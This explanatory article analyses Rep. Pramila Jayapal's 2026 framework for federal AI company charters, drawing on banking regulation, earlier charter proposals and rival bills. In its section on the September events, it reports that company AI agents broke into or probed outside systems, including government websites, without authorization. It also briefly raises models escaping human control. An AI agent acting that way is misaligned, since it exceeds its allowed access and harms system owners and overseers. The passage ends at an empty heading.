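# Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal charters for AI companies

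## The proposal and where it stands

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Seattle, proposes that no AI company may operate in the United States without a federal charter. A charter is a grant that lets a company exist or do a kind of business on certain conditions, and the government can withdraw it. Jayapal takes the idea mainly from banking, where a federal office charters national banks and then supervises them. On 1 October 2026, her office released the National AI Charter Act as a framework, which outlines what a law should contain. She has not introduced it in Congress as a bill. According to that day's press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), the government would shut down AI companies that reject a charter's terms, break them or put the public in danger.

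Some of the coverage called the framework a bill. *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026) is a same-day news report from Common Dreams. Jayapal herself spoke of "this bill" in her release, and the release's title uses the word "introducing" for the framework, which is the verb Congress uses for filing a bill. A bill has a number and a full legal text, and goes to a committee that can amend it and vote on it. Congress has no such bill to vote on here, and several points that a company's lawyers would want settled are still open.

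Some accounts also misdate the proposal to November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication on internet policy, ran a long article about it. The article, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), came out on 28 November, eight weeks after the release. It gives the correct date and correctly calls the proposal a framework.

### Jayapal and her district

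Jayapal won her House seat in 2016, after founding OneAmerica, an immigrant advocacy organization, and serving in the Washington State Senate. She formerly chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House, and sits on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law. She also co-chairs the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group of members who campaign against dominant companies. In June 2026, she and her fellow co-chairs, Chris Deluzio, Angie Craig and Pat Ryan, pressed Uber and Lyft over reports that the companies used AI to charge passengers different prices for the same route (Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio, *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, 2026).

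Her district, Washington's 7th, covers most of Seattle and some nearby communities and includes Amazon's headquarters. Still, she has been one of the company's harsher critics. At a congressional antitrust hearing, she questioned Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, about the company's use of data from the independent merchants who sell on its site. According to Modern Retail's *How Pramila Jayapal became Amazon’s biggest critic in Congress*, she quoted a former employee who compared Amazon's approach to data to a "candy shop".

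The charter framework combines limits on what a company may own with limits on what its software may do to people, and makes the company's right to operate depend on both. Jayapal had earlier proposed each kind of limit in a separate bill. In 2021 she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning other businesses when that creates a conflict of interest. The Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law. In December 2025, she joined three other House Democrats and Senator Edward Markey in reintroducing the AI Civil Rights Act, which would set federal limits on the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions, according to New India Abroad's *Rep. Jayapal reintroduces AI Civil Rights Act in Congress*.

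Jayapal says her constituents want this. In a KIRO 7 interview on 11 September, *Rep. Jayapal on Tariffs, AI, Bite of Seattle Response* (2026), she said that 60% of them work for "these companies" and that they also favor regulation. The figure can hardly be right as stated, because a House district's roughly 760,000 residents include children and retirees. She cited no poll to show what they favor. Still, many of her voters make their living from the industry, and a proposal to break up Amazon carries more political risk for her than for most members.

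### From the September hearing to the December interview

The proposal came out of events in September 2026. A researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI threatened human existence, and the resignation went viral. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites, without authorization. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law with which to respond.

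That gap remained even though members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by the middle of the month, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two bills on AI safety, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the leading companies. In 2025 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, had reported that no federal regulations governed the development or deployment of AI. General laws on fraud, discrimination or product safety can apply to AI companies, so the statement is true only of rules written for AI. On 24 September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general was still asking Congress for such rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked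 AI* (2026).

Jayapal held a hearing that same month on Big Tech and "surveillance AI", a phrase she uses for AI that depends on tracking what people do. Targeted News Service carried her office's account of the hearing on 17 September. Republicans then controlled the House and its committees, so she presumably convened the event herself, outside the formal committee process. She heard from a researcher on AI policy, someone who used to work at Meta and one of the founders of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice.

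A mother named Leila also testified, and Jayapal retells her testimony at the start of her 10 October article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026). Leila's son Sam, who was 19, had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for advice on using drugs responsibly. In Jayapal's account, the chatbot gave him false and dangerous medical information, nobody alerted the authorities when he typed that he was having trouble breathing, and he died in his room. Jayapal uses the case to argue that companies should have to meet conditions before they reach the public, because a penalty afterward would not have helped Sam. The case alone cannot show that a charter would have prevented his death, which would depend on what the government tested for and whether the test caught the fault.

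The framework's release followed on 1 October, and the article nine days later addressed readers of The Capitol Forum, an antitrust and mergers news service. On 13 October the magazine The American Prospect published an interview with Jayapal on its podcast, *Organized Money*. Dayen (2026) introduced the episode by asking why the country needs new regulations if it does not enforce the laws it has. The question is fair, and Swenson partly answers it in the release. The charter would leave existing federal, state and local laws in force, and conduct that those laws already forbid would also violate the charter, with mandatory consequences. This would help where current penalties are too weak, but much less where officials have strong powers and choose not to use them, since someone would have to enforce the charter too.

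Broadband Breakfast's article of 28 November partly served to announce a public interview with Jayapal. Drew Clark, the publication's chief executive, interviewed her on 1 December at the National Press Club in Washington about the agenda of the Congress that Democrats will control from January. Saxena (2026) reported three days later, in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, that when Jayapal was asked whether Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, would have to sell either its infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would.

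### What a charter is

To form a company today, most American founders need only file a short document with a state, very often Delaware, and pay a fee. The state does not ask whether the business will be useful or safe. In the early United States, a company that wanted to run a bank, a canal or a toll road usually needed its own act of the legislature, which could fix what the company was allowed to do, how much capital it had to raise and how many years it would last. During the nineteenth century, the states replaced these special charters with general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the formal requirements set up a company. They did so partly because legislators often granted charters to friends and to people who paid them, which casts doubt on Dayen's description of corporate charters as an "old but reliable method" of regulation.

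Under Jayapal's proposed charter, an AI company could not start operating until a public body agreed, and could continue only while it kept to the terms. Under an ordinary rule, a company may sell what it likes until somebody shows that it has broken the law. A regulator or an injured person has to discover and prove the breach, often over several years, and the company usually pays a fine or damages and carries on. Swenson's release describes the charter requirements as a "mandatory price of entry" into the industry and a condition for staying in it. It argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor truly deter companies from repeating it.

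With only ordinary rules in place, a company that wants to offer a new chatbot to teenagers can launch it immediately, and if the product turns out to be dangerous, families and state attorneys general go to court. Under a charter system, the company would first need permission to be in the business at all, and it could lose that permission after a serious failure. Charters would also change who is harmed by regulators' mistakes. Acting too late under ordinary rules hurts the users of a bad product, while a slow or overly cautious chartering body hurts people who would have used a good product and the companies, perhaps small ones, that wanted to make it.

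The model for the proposal is the national bank charter, a federal license to run a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury that Congress created in 1863, grants these charters. Applicants send the OCC a business plan, evidence of their capital and the names of the proposed directors and managers, and the OCC can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Its examiners then inspect the bank's books and management at regular intervals. The OCC can order a bank to stop a practice, remove its officers or, as a last resort, close it. Swenson speaks of "round-the-clock" federal oversight, which is roughly true for the largest banks, where examiners work permanently, but examiners visit small banks only every year or year and a half. A bank can also choose a state charter instead, as most American banks do, but Jayapal would not give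 AI companies that option.

Jayapal models the charter partly on bank regulation and partly on the federal testing that she says nuclear materials and dangerous weapons must undergo before release. The OCC judges whether a bank is sound and well run, but it does not test each new product before customers can use it. Her charter would therefore combine a license for the company with approval of its riskier products.

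### Infrastructure, AI systems and platforms

The framework would also restrict what a chartered company may own. Three terms help explain these restrictions. AI infrastructure means the chips, data centers and cloud services that developers use to train and run AI. An AI system is a model or a product built on one, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A platform is an online service, such as a search engine, social network or online marketplace, that large numbers of people use to find information, goods or one another.

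Amazon has all of these. Its infrastructure includes Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. Its AI systems include the Nova models it develops, and its online store, where outside merchants sell alongside Amazon, is a platform. Google is similar, with its data centers, Gemini models and search engine.

Jayapal's proposal would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so that the firms that control chips and cloud computing do not also control the models that depend on them. It would also bar AI companies from running search engines or social networks, so that AI is no longer, in the words of the release, "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". Saxena compares the split between infrastructure and systems to Congress's separation of commercial and investment banks after the crash of 1929.

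Some products are hard to classify as either infrastructure or AI products. Amazon Web Services' Bedrock lets customers use ready-made models, including models from other developers, on Amazon's computers. It resembles infrastructure because Amazon rents out machines that run somebody else's model, but it looks like an AI product to customers because they are buying the model's output. Jayapal's answer of 1 December makes clear that Amazon would have to divide its business, but not which part would include Bedrock.

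A larger gap is the question of which companies the law would cover. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The term might mean only the few dozen firms that train large models, or it could include a hospital that adapts a freely available model to read X-rays and a three-person startup that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's models. Under the broader definition, even the hospital and the startup would need a federal charter before they could open for business.

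## What a company would have to do to get and keep a charter

Broadband Breakfast reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would need approval from a new federal body, the National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

A billion-dollar AI company may have little more than a plan and some well-known researchers, while in most industries a company worth that much has years of business for legislators to examine. In July 2025, investors valued the startup Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion before it had released a product. Under Jayapal's proposal, Congress would have had to decide whether such a company could operate before there was anything to test. The $1 billion threshold covers companies that investors expect to become powerful, which may be what Jayapal wants, but it is a poor guide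 to danger. A $50 million startup with a model that designs viruses could be a greater threat than a $5 billion maker of transcription software, yet only the software maker would need Congress's approval.

Ten years is also a long time in the AI industry. A ten-year charter granted when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still have almost six years left. For most of a charter's term, the company's continuing duties would matter more than the prospect of renewal.

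### The Charter Authority

Besides chartering the smaller companies, the Authority would oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The OCC is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so it needs no annual appropriation from Congress. An agency with its own income can keep its examiners working through a budget fight, but it depends on the companies it regulates. If two or three AI companies paid most of the fees, the Authority would lose much of its budget by closing one of them. How the fees are calculated also matters. The OCC charges banks mainly according to their assets, which would be a strange measure for a software startup, and a flat fee would burden the smallest companies most.

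State attorneys general already bring consumer protection cases against technology companies, so the council could alert the Authority early to public complaints. But its members would be advisers and could not make the Authority act. Only the person or board in charge could do that, and Broadband Breakfast's description of the Authority does not identify who that would be. A rival proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders is more specific about its regulator. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says the president would nominate seven bipartisan commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

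### Ownership, boards and workers

The charter would separate ownership of infrastructure from ownership of AI systems and ban chartered companies from running search engines or social networks. Broadband Breakfast reports that these companies also could not own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns a drug discovery business called Isomorphic Labs, so it would presumably have to give up either that business or its AI models.

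Jayapal would also prohibit some looser ties between companies. Two companies could not have interlocking executive boards, meaning the same people could not help run both. They could not hold cross-equity stakes, which probably include the shares Amazon and Google have bought in Anthropic while also renting computers to it. Exclusive bundling deals, such as offering a model only to customers of one cloud service, would be illegal. A company that used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face a separation order, even if it had met every ownership rule when it received its charter.

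Each company's board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The company would also have to recognize union representation and bargain with its workers. Federal labor law already requires employers to bargain once most workers in a unit have chosen a union. But an employer who refuses generally faces an order to bargain rather than a fine, and can spend years contesting it. Under a charter, a company that refused could lose its business. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a startup where nobody has tried to organize a union.

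### Safety duties

Every quarter, executives would have to certify under penalty of perjury that their company was safe and complied with its charter. Heads of listed companies already sign a similar statement about their accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. But standards for judging whether an AI model is safe are less settled than the detailed standards for accounts. To convict an executive of perjury, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive did not believe the statement, so an honest mistake would not be a crime, and an executive who deliberately avoided bad news would be hard to convict.

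According to Broadband Breakfast, each company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. An executive who signed the certificate after receiving a written warning from that officer could hardly plead ignorance.

Companies would also have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Taken literally, a duty to prevent harm is stricter than the duty carmakers have, which is to build reasonably safe cars, not to prevent every crash. Courts might ask only whether an AI company took reasonable care, or they might treat any serious harm as a breach. When the penalty is closure, the choice of standard could matter more to a company than all its other safety duties.

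Before releasing a high-risk AI system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval for it, separate from the charter. Government officials and certified nonprofits could test the system again once people were using it. The company would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order.

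Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum that the charter system would ban companies from deploying models with "rogue capabilities and catastrophic risks", including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Read literally, the ban would keep every general-purpose model off the market, because any chatbot that can write letters can help someone write a fraudulent one. She presumably means serious crimes, but a bill would have to specify which.

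Another proposal in Congress has a tighter definition. It covers foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The harm must come from a model that helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A company's lawyers could at least apply this test, even if the number 50 is debatable.

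### Data, copyright and likenesses

AI companies could not use copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses without permission, Broadband Breakfast reports. Swenson adds a ban on "predatory commercial surveillance", which would stop companies from training AI on data collected by tracking what people do online.

The copyright rule could change the law considerably. Developers have trained their models on huge numbers of copyrighted books and articles, usually without asking, and argue that this is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco largely accepted that argument in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in the Anthropic case held that the company had no right to build a library of pirated books. If "authorization" means the owner's consent, a company could violate its charter by training on copyrighted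 work without consent, even if a court had ruled that the training was fair use.

That does not quite match the press release, in which Swenson writes that the framework would confirm the many ways existing laws apply to AI, so that judges would not have to interpret them case by case. This description is fair for trade secrets, which federal law already protects, but on training with books, Congress would be replacing the judges' answer with a different one. Congress would also have to decide what happens to models already on sale. If the rule applied strictly from the first day, the leading developers might have no product they could lawfully offer, unless they had time to buy licenses or train new models.

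A likeness is a person's face, voice or other recognizable features. State laws protect likenesses unevenly, so a federal rule would give many people a right they lack today. Jayapal says her proposal would protect people from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. Requiring consent would do that, but without exceptions it would also let politicians block satire about themselves.

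The limit on surveillance data is easiest to apply to the browsing and location histories that companies collect across many websites and apps. It is harder to apply to chatbot conversations. People type these in deliberately, so "tracking" is an odd word for collecting them, but they often contain more private information than a browsing history does.

### Banned uses

Jayapal also lists things that companies could not do with AI even if they had obtained the data properly. One is surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to decide what price that customer sees. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* describes private companies exploiting "extraordinary amounts of data" to set individualized prices for things people need to survive. For example, two people might look up the same flight at the same moment, and the airline might charge one of them more because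 her searches suggest that she has to get to a funeral. A fare that rises for everybody before a holiday is not surveillance pricing. Personal discounts are harder to classify, since a supermarket that sends a shopper coupons based on past purchases is also setting an individual price, and many shoppers like the coupons.

AI could not deny or delay access to healthcare, housing or public benefits either, Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum. This is stricter than her AI Civil Rights Act, which would give people a right to have a human review an automated decision, according to New India Abroad. That bill would still let organizations use algorithms to make such decisions, while the charter would apparently bar an AI system from refusing anyone in the first place. The effect of the ban would depend largely on what counts as a refusal by AI. An insurer might have a clerk approve every rejection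 its software recommends, several a minute, and say that a human made the decision.

A charter binds the AI company, but its customer, such as an insurer or landlord, makes the decision that could break the rule. To protect its charter, the company would have to write limits into its contracts and check that these customers complied, or stop selling to them.

The charter would rule out chatbots for children that build emotional dependence, push eating disorder content or enable suicidal thoughts. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot recommends starvation diets, but emotional dependence is much harder to discover before release because it may take months to develop. The company would also need to know which of its users are children, which probably means checking everyone's age. Rules for children would not have covered Leila's son Sam, who was 19, though the general duty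 to prevent harm might have.

### The Monopoly Data Tax and AI bonds

Jayapal wants a Monopoly Data Tax to return some of the money Big Tech has already made from personal data. In The Capitol Forum, she says Americans "are owed" this wealth for the tracking of their locations, searches, shopping habits and relationships. The tax would fund direct payouts to all Americans, according to Swenson.

Unlike the charter's other terms, this tax would fall mostly on companies that run search engines and social networks. If the ownership rules worked as Jayapal intends, those companies would no longer be in the AI business and would not hold charters, so Congress would have to collect the tax from them through ordinary tax law.

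It would also have to decide what to tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a general data tax, a surveillance data tax and a data broker tax as separate options, with AI model makers, platforms and data brokers as the payers for the group. Jayapal's description is closest to a surveillance data tax on platforms. But she speaks of taking back gains, and gains from data are hard to measure. When someone searches Google for running shoes and sees an advertisement for them, Google earns money partly from what it knows about the person and partly from the search words, which would be worth something even if it knew nothing else. By contrast, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

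The payouts could easily disappoint people. Sanders's bill would give the public half of the largest AI companies, creating a fund of about $7 trillion. An initial 5% annual dividend from that fund would pay everyone an estimated $1,000, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). A data tax would have to raise about $340 billion a year to match that payment. Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, made a combined profit of about $160 billion in 2024. A tax that took all of it would have paid each American less than $500. A one-time levy on many years of past gains could raise more, but it would be more vulnerable in court and people would get the money only once.

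Broadband Breakfast also groups "AI bonds" with the framework's provisions on data and workers. Jayapal does not mention them in her Capitol Forum article, and the term could mean very different things. An AI company could post a bond to cover harm to the public, much as mining companies often have to post bonds that the state can use to clean up a site if they go bankrupt. The term could also mean a loan that investors make to a company or a government, which would raise money but not insure against harm.

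### Losing the charter

A company that put the public in danger could lose its right to operate without breaking any particular rule. Executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offenses, Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, so prosecutors could charge an executive who released a model despite alarming test results, even if the executive had never lied in a quarterly certificate.

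Swenson calls the consequences of a violation "serious" and "mandatory". Mandatory penalties make it harder for officials to spare a company with allies in the White House, but they can also make officials reluctant to find a violation. If the only penalty for a late safety report were closing a company that millions of people and thousands of businesses relied on, the Authority would probably avoid ruling that the report was late. A workable bill would need lighter penalties for minor offenses.

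The charter would not override other federal, state or local laws, so an AI company would have to satisfy both the Authority and every state where it does business. National banks, by contrast, are exempt from some state laws because of their federal charter. Because illegal conduct would also violate the AI company's charter, a case under one state's consumer law could endanger its right to operate in all fifty states. Congress would have to decide whether the Authority could act on a state's accusation or must wait for a court to rule.

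### Who counts as an AI company

All of these terms apply to "AI companies", but the press release doesn't define the phrase, and its wording suggests two different meanings. Jayapal says anyone who wants "to be an AI company" must get a charter, which suggests a business that makes or sells AI. But Swenson writes that companies would need the charter "to operate AI", which could include any business that runs a model for its own purposes.

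The broad reading conflicts with the ownership rules. Many banks build software that spots fraud, and drug makers train models to search for new medicines. If this made them AI companies, they would need charters, and chartered companies could not own banking or pharmaceutical businesses. A bank would have to give up either its fraud software or its banking business, which Jayapal presumably does not want.

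A narrow definition avoids the problem but weakens the bans. If only companies that sell AI to others needed charters, an insurer could build its own model to reject claims, and a retailer could write its own pricing software, without answering to the Authority. Both could then do what Jayapal wants to forbid. She could solve this by applying the ownership limits to a small group of large developers and the bans on harmful uses to everyone, but for most businesses the bans would then be ordinary laws rather than charter conditions.

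Other proposals use numerical thresholds. The discussion draft with the 50-person test applies its binding requirements to developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those thresholds exclude the hospital and the tutoring startup, but also some small companies that could do real damage. When Saxena's publication asked about Amazon, Jayapal's answer showed that she means to include a very large company even if AI is only one of its many businesses. But a company could not use that answer to determine whether it is too small or too ordinary to need a charter.

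### A startup that outgrows its charter

A hypothetical startup is clearly an AI company and is worth $900 million, so it applies to the Charter Authority and gets a ten-year charter. A year later, it sells investors $100 million of new shares at a price that values the whole company at $1.2 billion.

If the company had applied after the sale, it would have needed Congress's approval. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's account, the company's duties would have been the same either way, since none of those listed depends on size. But the account gives no rule for a company that crosses the $1 billion line while its charter is running.

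The startup might need a vote in Congress as soon as it crossed the threshold. Few investors would invest $100 million if Congress might then close the company, so they would probably make the deal conditional on the vote and wait. The founders could avoid the wait by selling the shares at a valuation of $990 million or by borrowing the money. They might also split the business into two companies worth $600 million each, though it is unclear from the framework whether that would work.

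The startup might instead keep its charter for the full ten years. It could raise money freely during that time, but the same terms would apply to a company that became one of the most powerful in the world. Anthropic started in 2021, and by September 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion. If it had received a ten-year charter in its first year, it would not have had to face Congress until 2031.

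A grace period might work better. The startup could have a year to apply to Congress and keep operating under its old charter until the vote. But Congress has so much other business that it may well never vote, and a grace period wouldn't settle what happens then.

Sanders's bill also has a size threshold, but it includes a rule for growth. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* states that the bill's tax would apply to new AI companies once they record $200 million in annual AI sales. Sales are a better measure than valuation because an auditor can check them. The startup's $1.2 billion valuation applies the price paid for one-twelfth of its shares in a private deal to all of its shares. If the next investors paid a third less per share, the company would be worth about $800 million before their money came in, again small enough for the Authority to charter.

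## The case for governing the whole company

Jayapal has sponsored narrower technology bills and could have proposed several more. Her case for a charter instead, which she makes in The Capitol Forum and her office makes in Swenson's release, runs roughly like this:

1. AI's harms to privacy, children, workers and competition share the same causes: a few companies' market power, business models that depend on surveillance, and the pursuit of profit.
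2. When Congress takes up these harms one at a time, lobbyists can divide the people who suffer them and stall each bill separately.
3. Fines after the event neither repair the damage nor stop companies from repeating it.
4. The government should therefore set conditions for the whole company, and meeting them should be the price of entering the business and staying in it.

The claim about shared causes is plausible for many consumer products. A company that sells advertising wants people to spend a lot of time on its service and wants to know a lot about them, so it has reason to build a chatbot that acts like a close friend and to keep what people tell the chatbot. If the company dominates its market, unhappy users have few alternatives.

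Other harms fit this argument less well. Someone can make a fake nude picture of a classmate with a free model on a home computer, without a monopoly or surveillance data. Commercial pressure may lead companies to test their AI agents too little, but a government laboratory that trained the same agent could also lose control of it, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably follow instructions.

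Two of the causes, safety and breaking up the largest companies, also conflict. Swenson describes the companies that control AI as "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom", but companies race because they have rivals. A monopolist could spend another six months on testing without being overtaken, and a breakup might give every developer more competitors to fear. Safety conditions that bound all the competitors would deal with this problem, but they would work whether or not Congress broke up any company.

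Jayapal has better evidence on fines. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, ordered Facebook to stop misleading users about their privacy. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. That was about one month's revenue, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the settlement got out. Judges can order more than payments, but they are often reluctant to restructure a company. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 a federal judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, which the court had earlier found to be an illegal monopoly.

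Still, large enough penalties can work. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in late 2021 it switched off its facial recognition system and promised to delete more than a billion face scans. Existing law also lets states seek court orders restricting what a company does. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Jayapal's point about fines therefore partly supports bigger fines and faster court orders, which Congress could provide without chartering companies.

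### Federal charters before AI

Americans have argued about federal charters since 1787, when the Constitutional Convention turned down James Madison's proposal to let Congress grant them. Congress chartered a few companies anyway, including the Union Pacific, which built part of the first transcontinental railroad. The states chartered nearly all the others. Legislatures voted on the early special charters one at a time, and often granted privileges, such as a monopoly on a river crossing, in exchange for a bridge or a canal. In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled that a charter was a contract that a state could not rewrite on its own, so legislatures began to reserve the right to amend or revoke new ones. Jayapal's proposal would bring back the legislative vote for the most valuable AI companies, and would have to guard against the favoritism that discredited the special charters.

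By 1900, reformers had a different complaint, which was that states with strict rules lost companies to states with looser ones. New Jersey had rewritten its corporation law to let one company own shares in others, and the trusts, the huge combinations that dominated industries such as oil and steel, incorporated there. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies moved to Delaware.

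Federal officials wanted to end this competition. In 1904 James Garfield, who ran the Bureau of Corporations, recommended a federal license for companies that traded across state lines. President William Howard Taft sent Congress a milder plan in 1910, under which companies could choose to incorporate federally. Those that did would have had to report to the government and, with some exceptions, could not have owned shares in other companies. In return, they would have gained protection from state interference.

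Taft's bill had too little support to pass. Defenders of state authority disliked it, many businesses didn't want the supervision, and some opponents of the trusts feared that a federal charter would make a monopoly look respectable. In 1914 Congress instead created the FTC and banned particular anticompetitive practices. Jayapal's charter would be compulsory and leave state law in force, so it would give companies less than Taft offered. But it could also make them look respectable. A company sued over a dangerous chatbot could tell the jury that the federal government had chartered the company and approved the product.

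In the 1930s, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming proposed federal licenses with labor conditions, including collective bargaining and a ban on child labor. His proposal was closer to Jayapal's mix of market rules and workers' rights. Congress never passed the licensing bill, but it protected collective bargaining in a 1935 law and restricted child labor in a 1938 law.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader revived the idea of federal charters in the 1970s. In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), he, Mark Green and Joel Seligman proposed them for about 700 of the largest companies. Each full-time outside director would have been responsible for an area such as employees, consumers or the environment. Jayapal's proposal similarly includes board seats for a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate.

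Nader blamed Delaware for attracting companies with laws that suited their managers. The law professor Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gave states a reason to write good laws. Winter's reply is reasonable about shareholders, but it doesn't address harm to people who live downstream of a company's factory. Business groups fought the campaign hard. By 1980 Nader's allies in Congress had retreated to the Corporate Democracy Act, a bill to set federal standards for big companies without chartering them, which also failed.

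Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 is the closest modern precedent for Jayapal's framework. It would have required a federal charter for every company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors, and the directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Warren introduced it with no realistic prospect of support from Republicans, who controlled both chambers, and the Senate never voted on it.

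Under Warren's plan, a state attorney general could ask a new office in the Commerce Department to revoke a company's charter for repeated and egregious lawbreaking. If the office agreed, the company would have a year to persuade Congress to let it keep the charter, perhaps on changed terms. Jayapal could adopt this procedure, since she already wants attorneys general to advise her Charter Authority. Warren's revenue threshold would also be easier to apply than Jayapal's valuation test. Unlike Nader and Warren, who exempted small businesses, Jayapal would charter companies of every size.

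Banking is the exception to these failures. Congress created national bank charters during the Civil War, when it needed buyers for government bonds and a uniform currency. Congress has never had such an urgent need to charter ordinary companies.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who want much less than Jayapal does, made a more recent argument for regulating AI companies as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, they objected to rules that apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computing power to train it.

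Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer can get better answers by letting a model work on a question for longer, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Some dangers also come from a company's conduct rather than from a particular product. Thieves might steal a model from a company with poor security, or engineers might let an unreleased model operate unchecked on the company's own network. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggested applying rules to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible threshold.

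This supports Jayapal's choice to regulate the company, but not most of her other proposals. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, wanted to regulate only a few developers that might cause a catastrophe, mainly by requiring them to disclose and follow good safety practices. They did not propose union directors, a ban on surveillance pricing or a breakup of Amazon.

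A $1 billion spending threshold would exclude a small startup with a dangerous model. Jayapal's proposal would still require that startup to get a charter, though it might require the same of many harmless startups.

### Public ownership

Bernie Sanders would go further and make the public a part owner. The Office of Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies in new shares until the government held half of each one. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing investors would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve. If the company later sold 10 million new shares, it would have to give the government another 10 million for free. Investors would presumably pay less for new shares on those terms.

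The tax would cover data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as companies that build or sell models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Officials would adjust that threshold every year as training became more efficient, which partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about compute thresholds. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, and only the AI business would then be taxed. Sanders and Jayapal therefore agree on breaking up at least part of Big Tech.

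Jayapal's and Sanders's proposals differ on who should control the companies. Under a charter, private owners would still choose most of the board, within limits the government set. Sanders's seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and put its own representatives on the boards. These representatives could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not successfully sue them for it. The government would receive half of each class of shares, so a founder could not outvote it by holding special shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone.

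Sanders argues that AI gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so humanity should share the proceeds. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so even a well-established fund does not provide a steady income.

His own fund might have trouble paying at all. It is supposed to distribute 5% of its value each year, but it can't be required to sell shares to do so. The cash would have to come mostly from dividends, and many fast-growing AI companies pay tiny dividends or none. Unless the commission chose to sell shares or Congress found the money elsewhere, the public could wait a long time for payments.

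Ownership also gives the government a reason to be lenient. If Congress passed both proposals, using Jayapal's charter to close a company would wipe out the public's half of it, along with any dividends people had come to expect. Jayapal's Authority would rely on industry fees, but it would not lose billions of dollars whenever it enforced the law.

### Khan, the unions and the consumer groups

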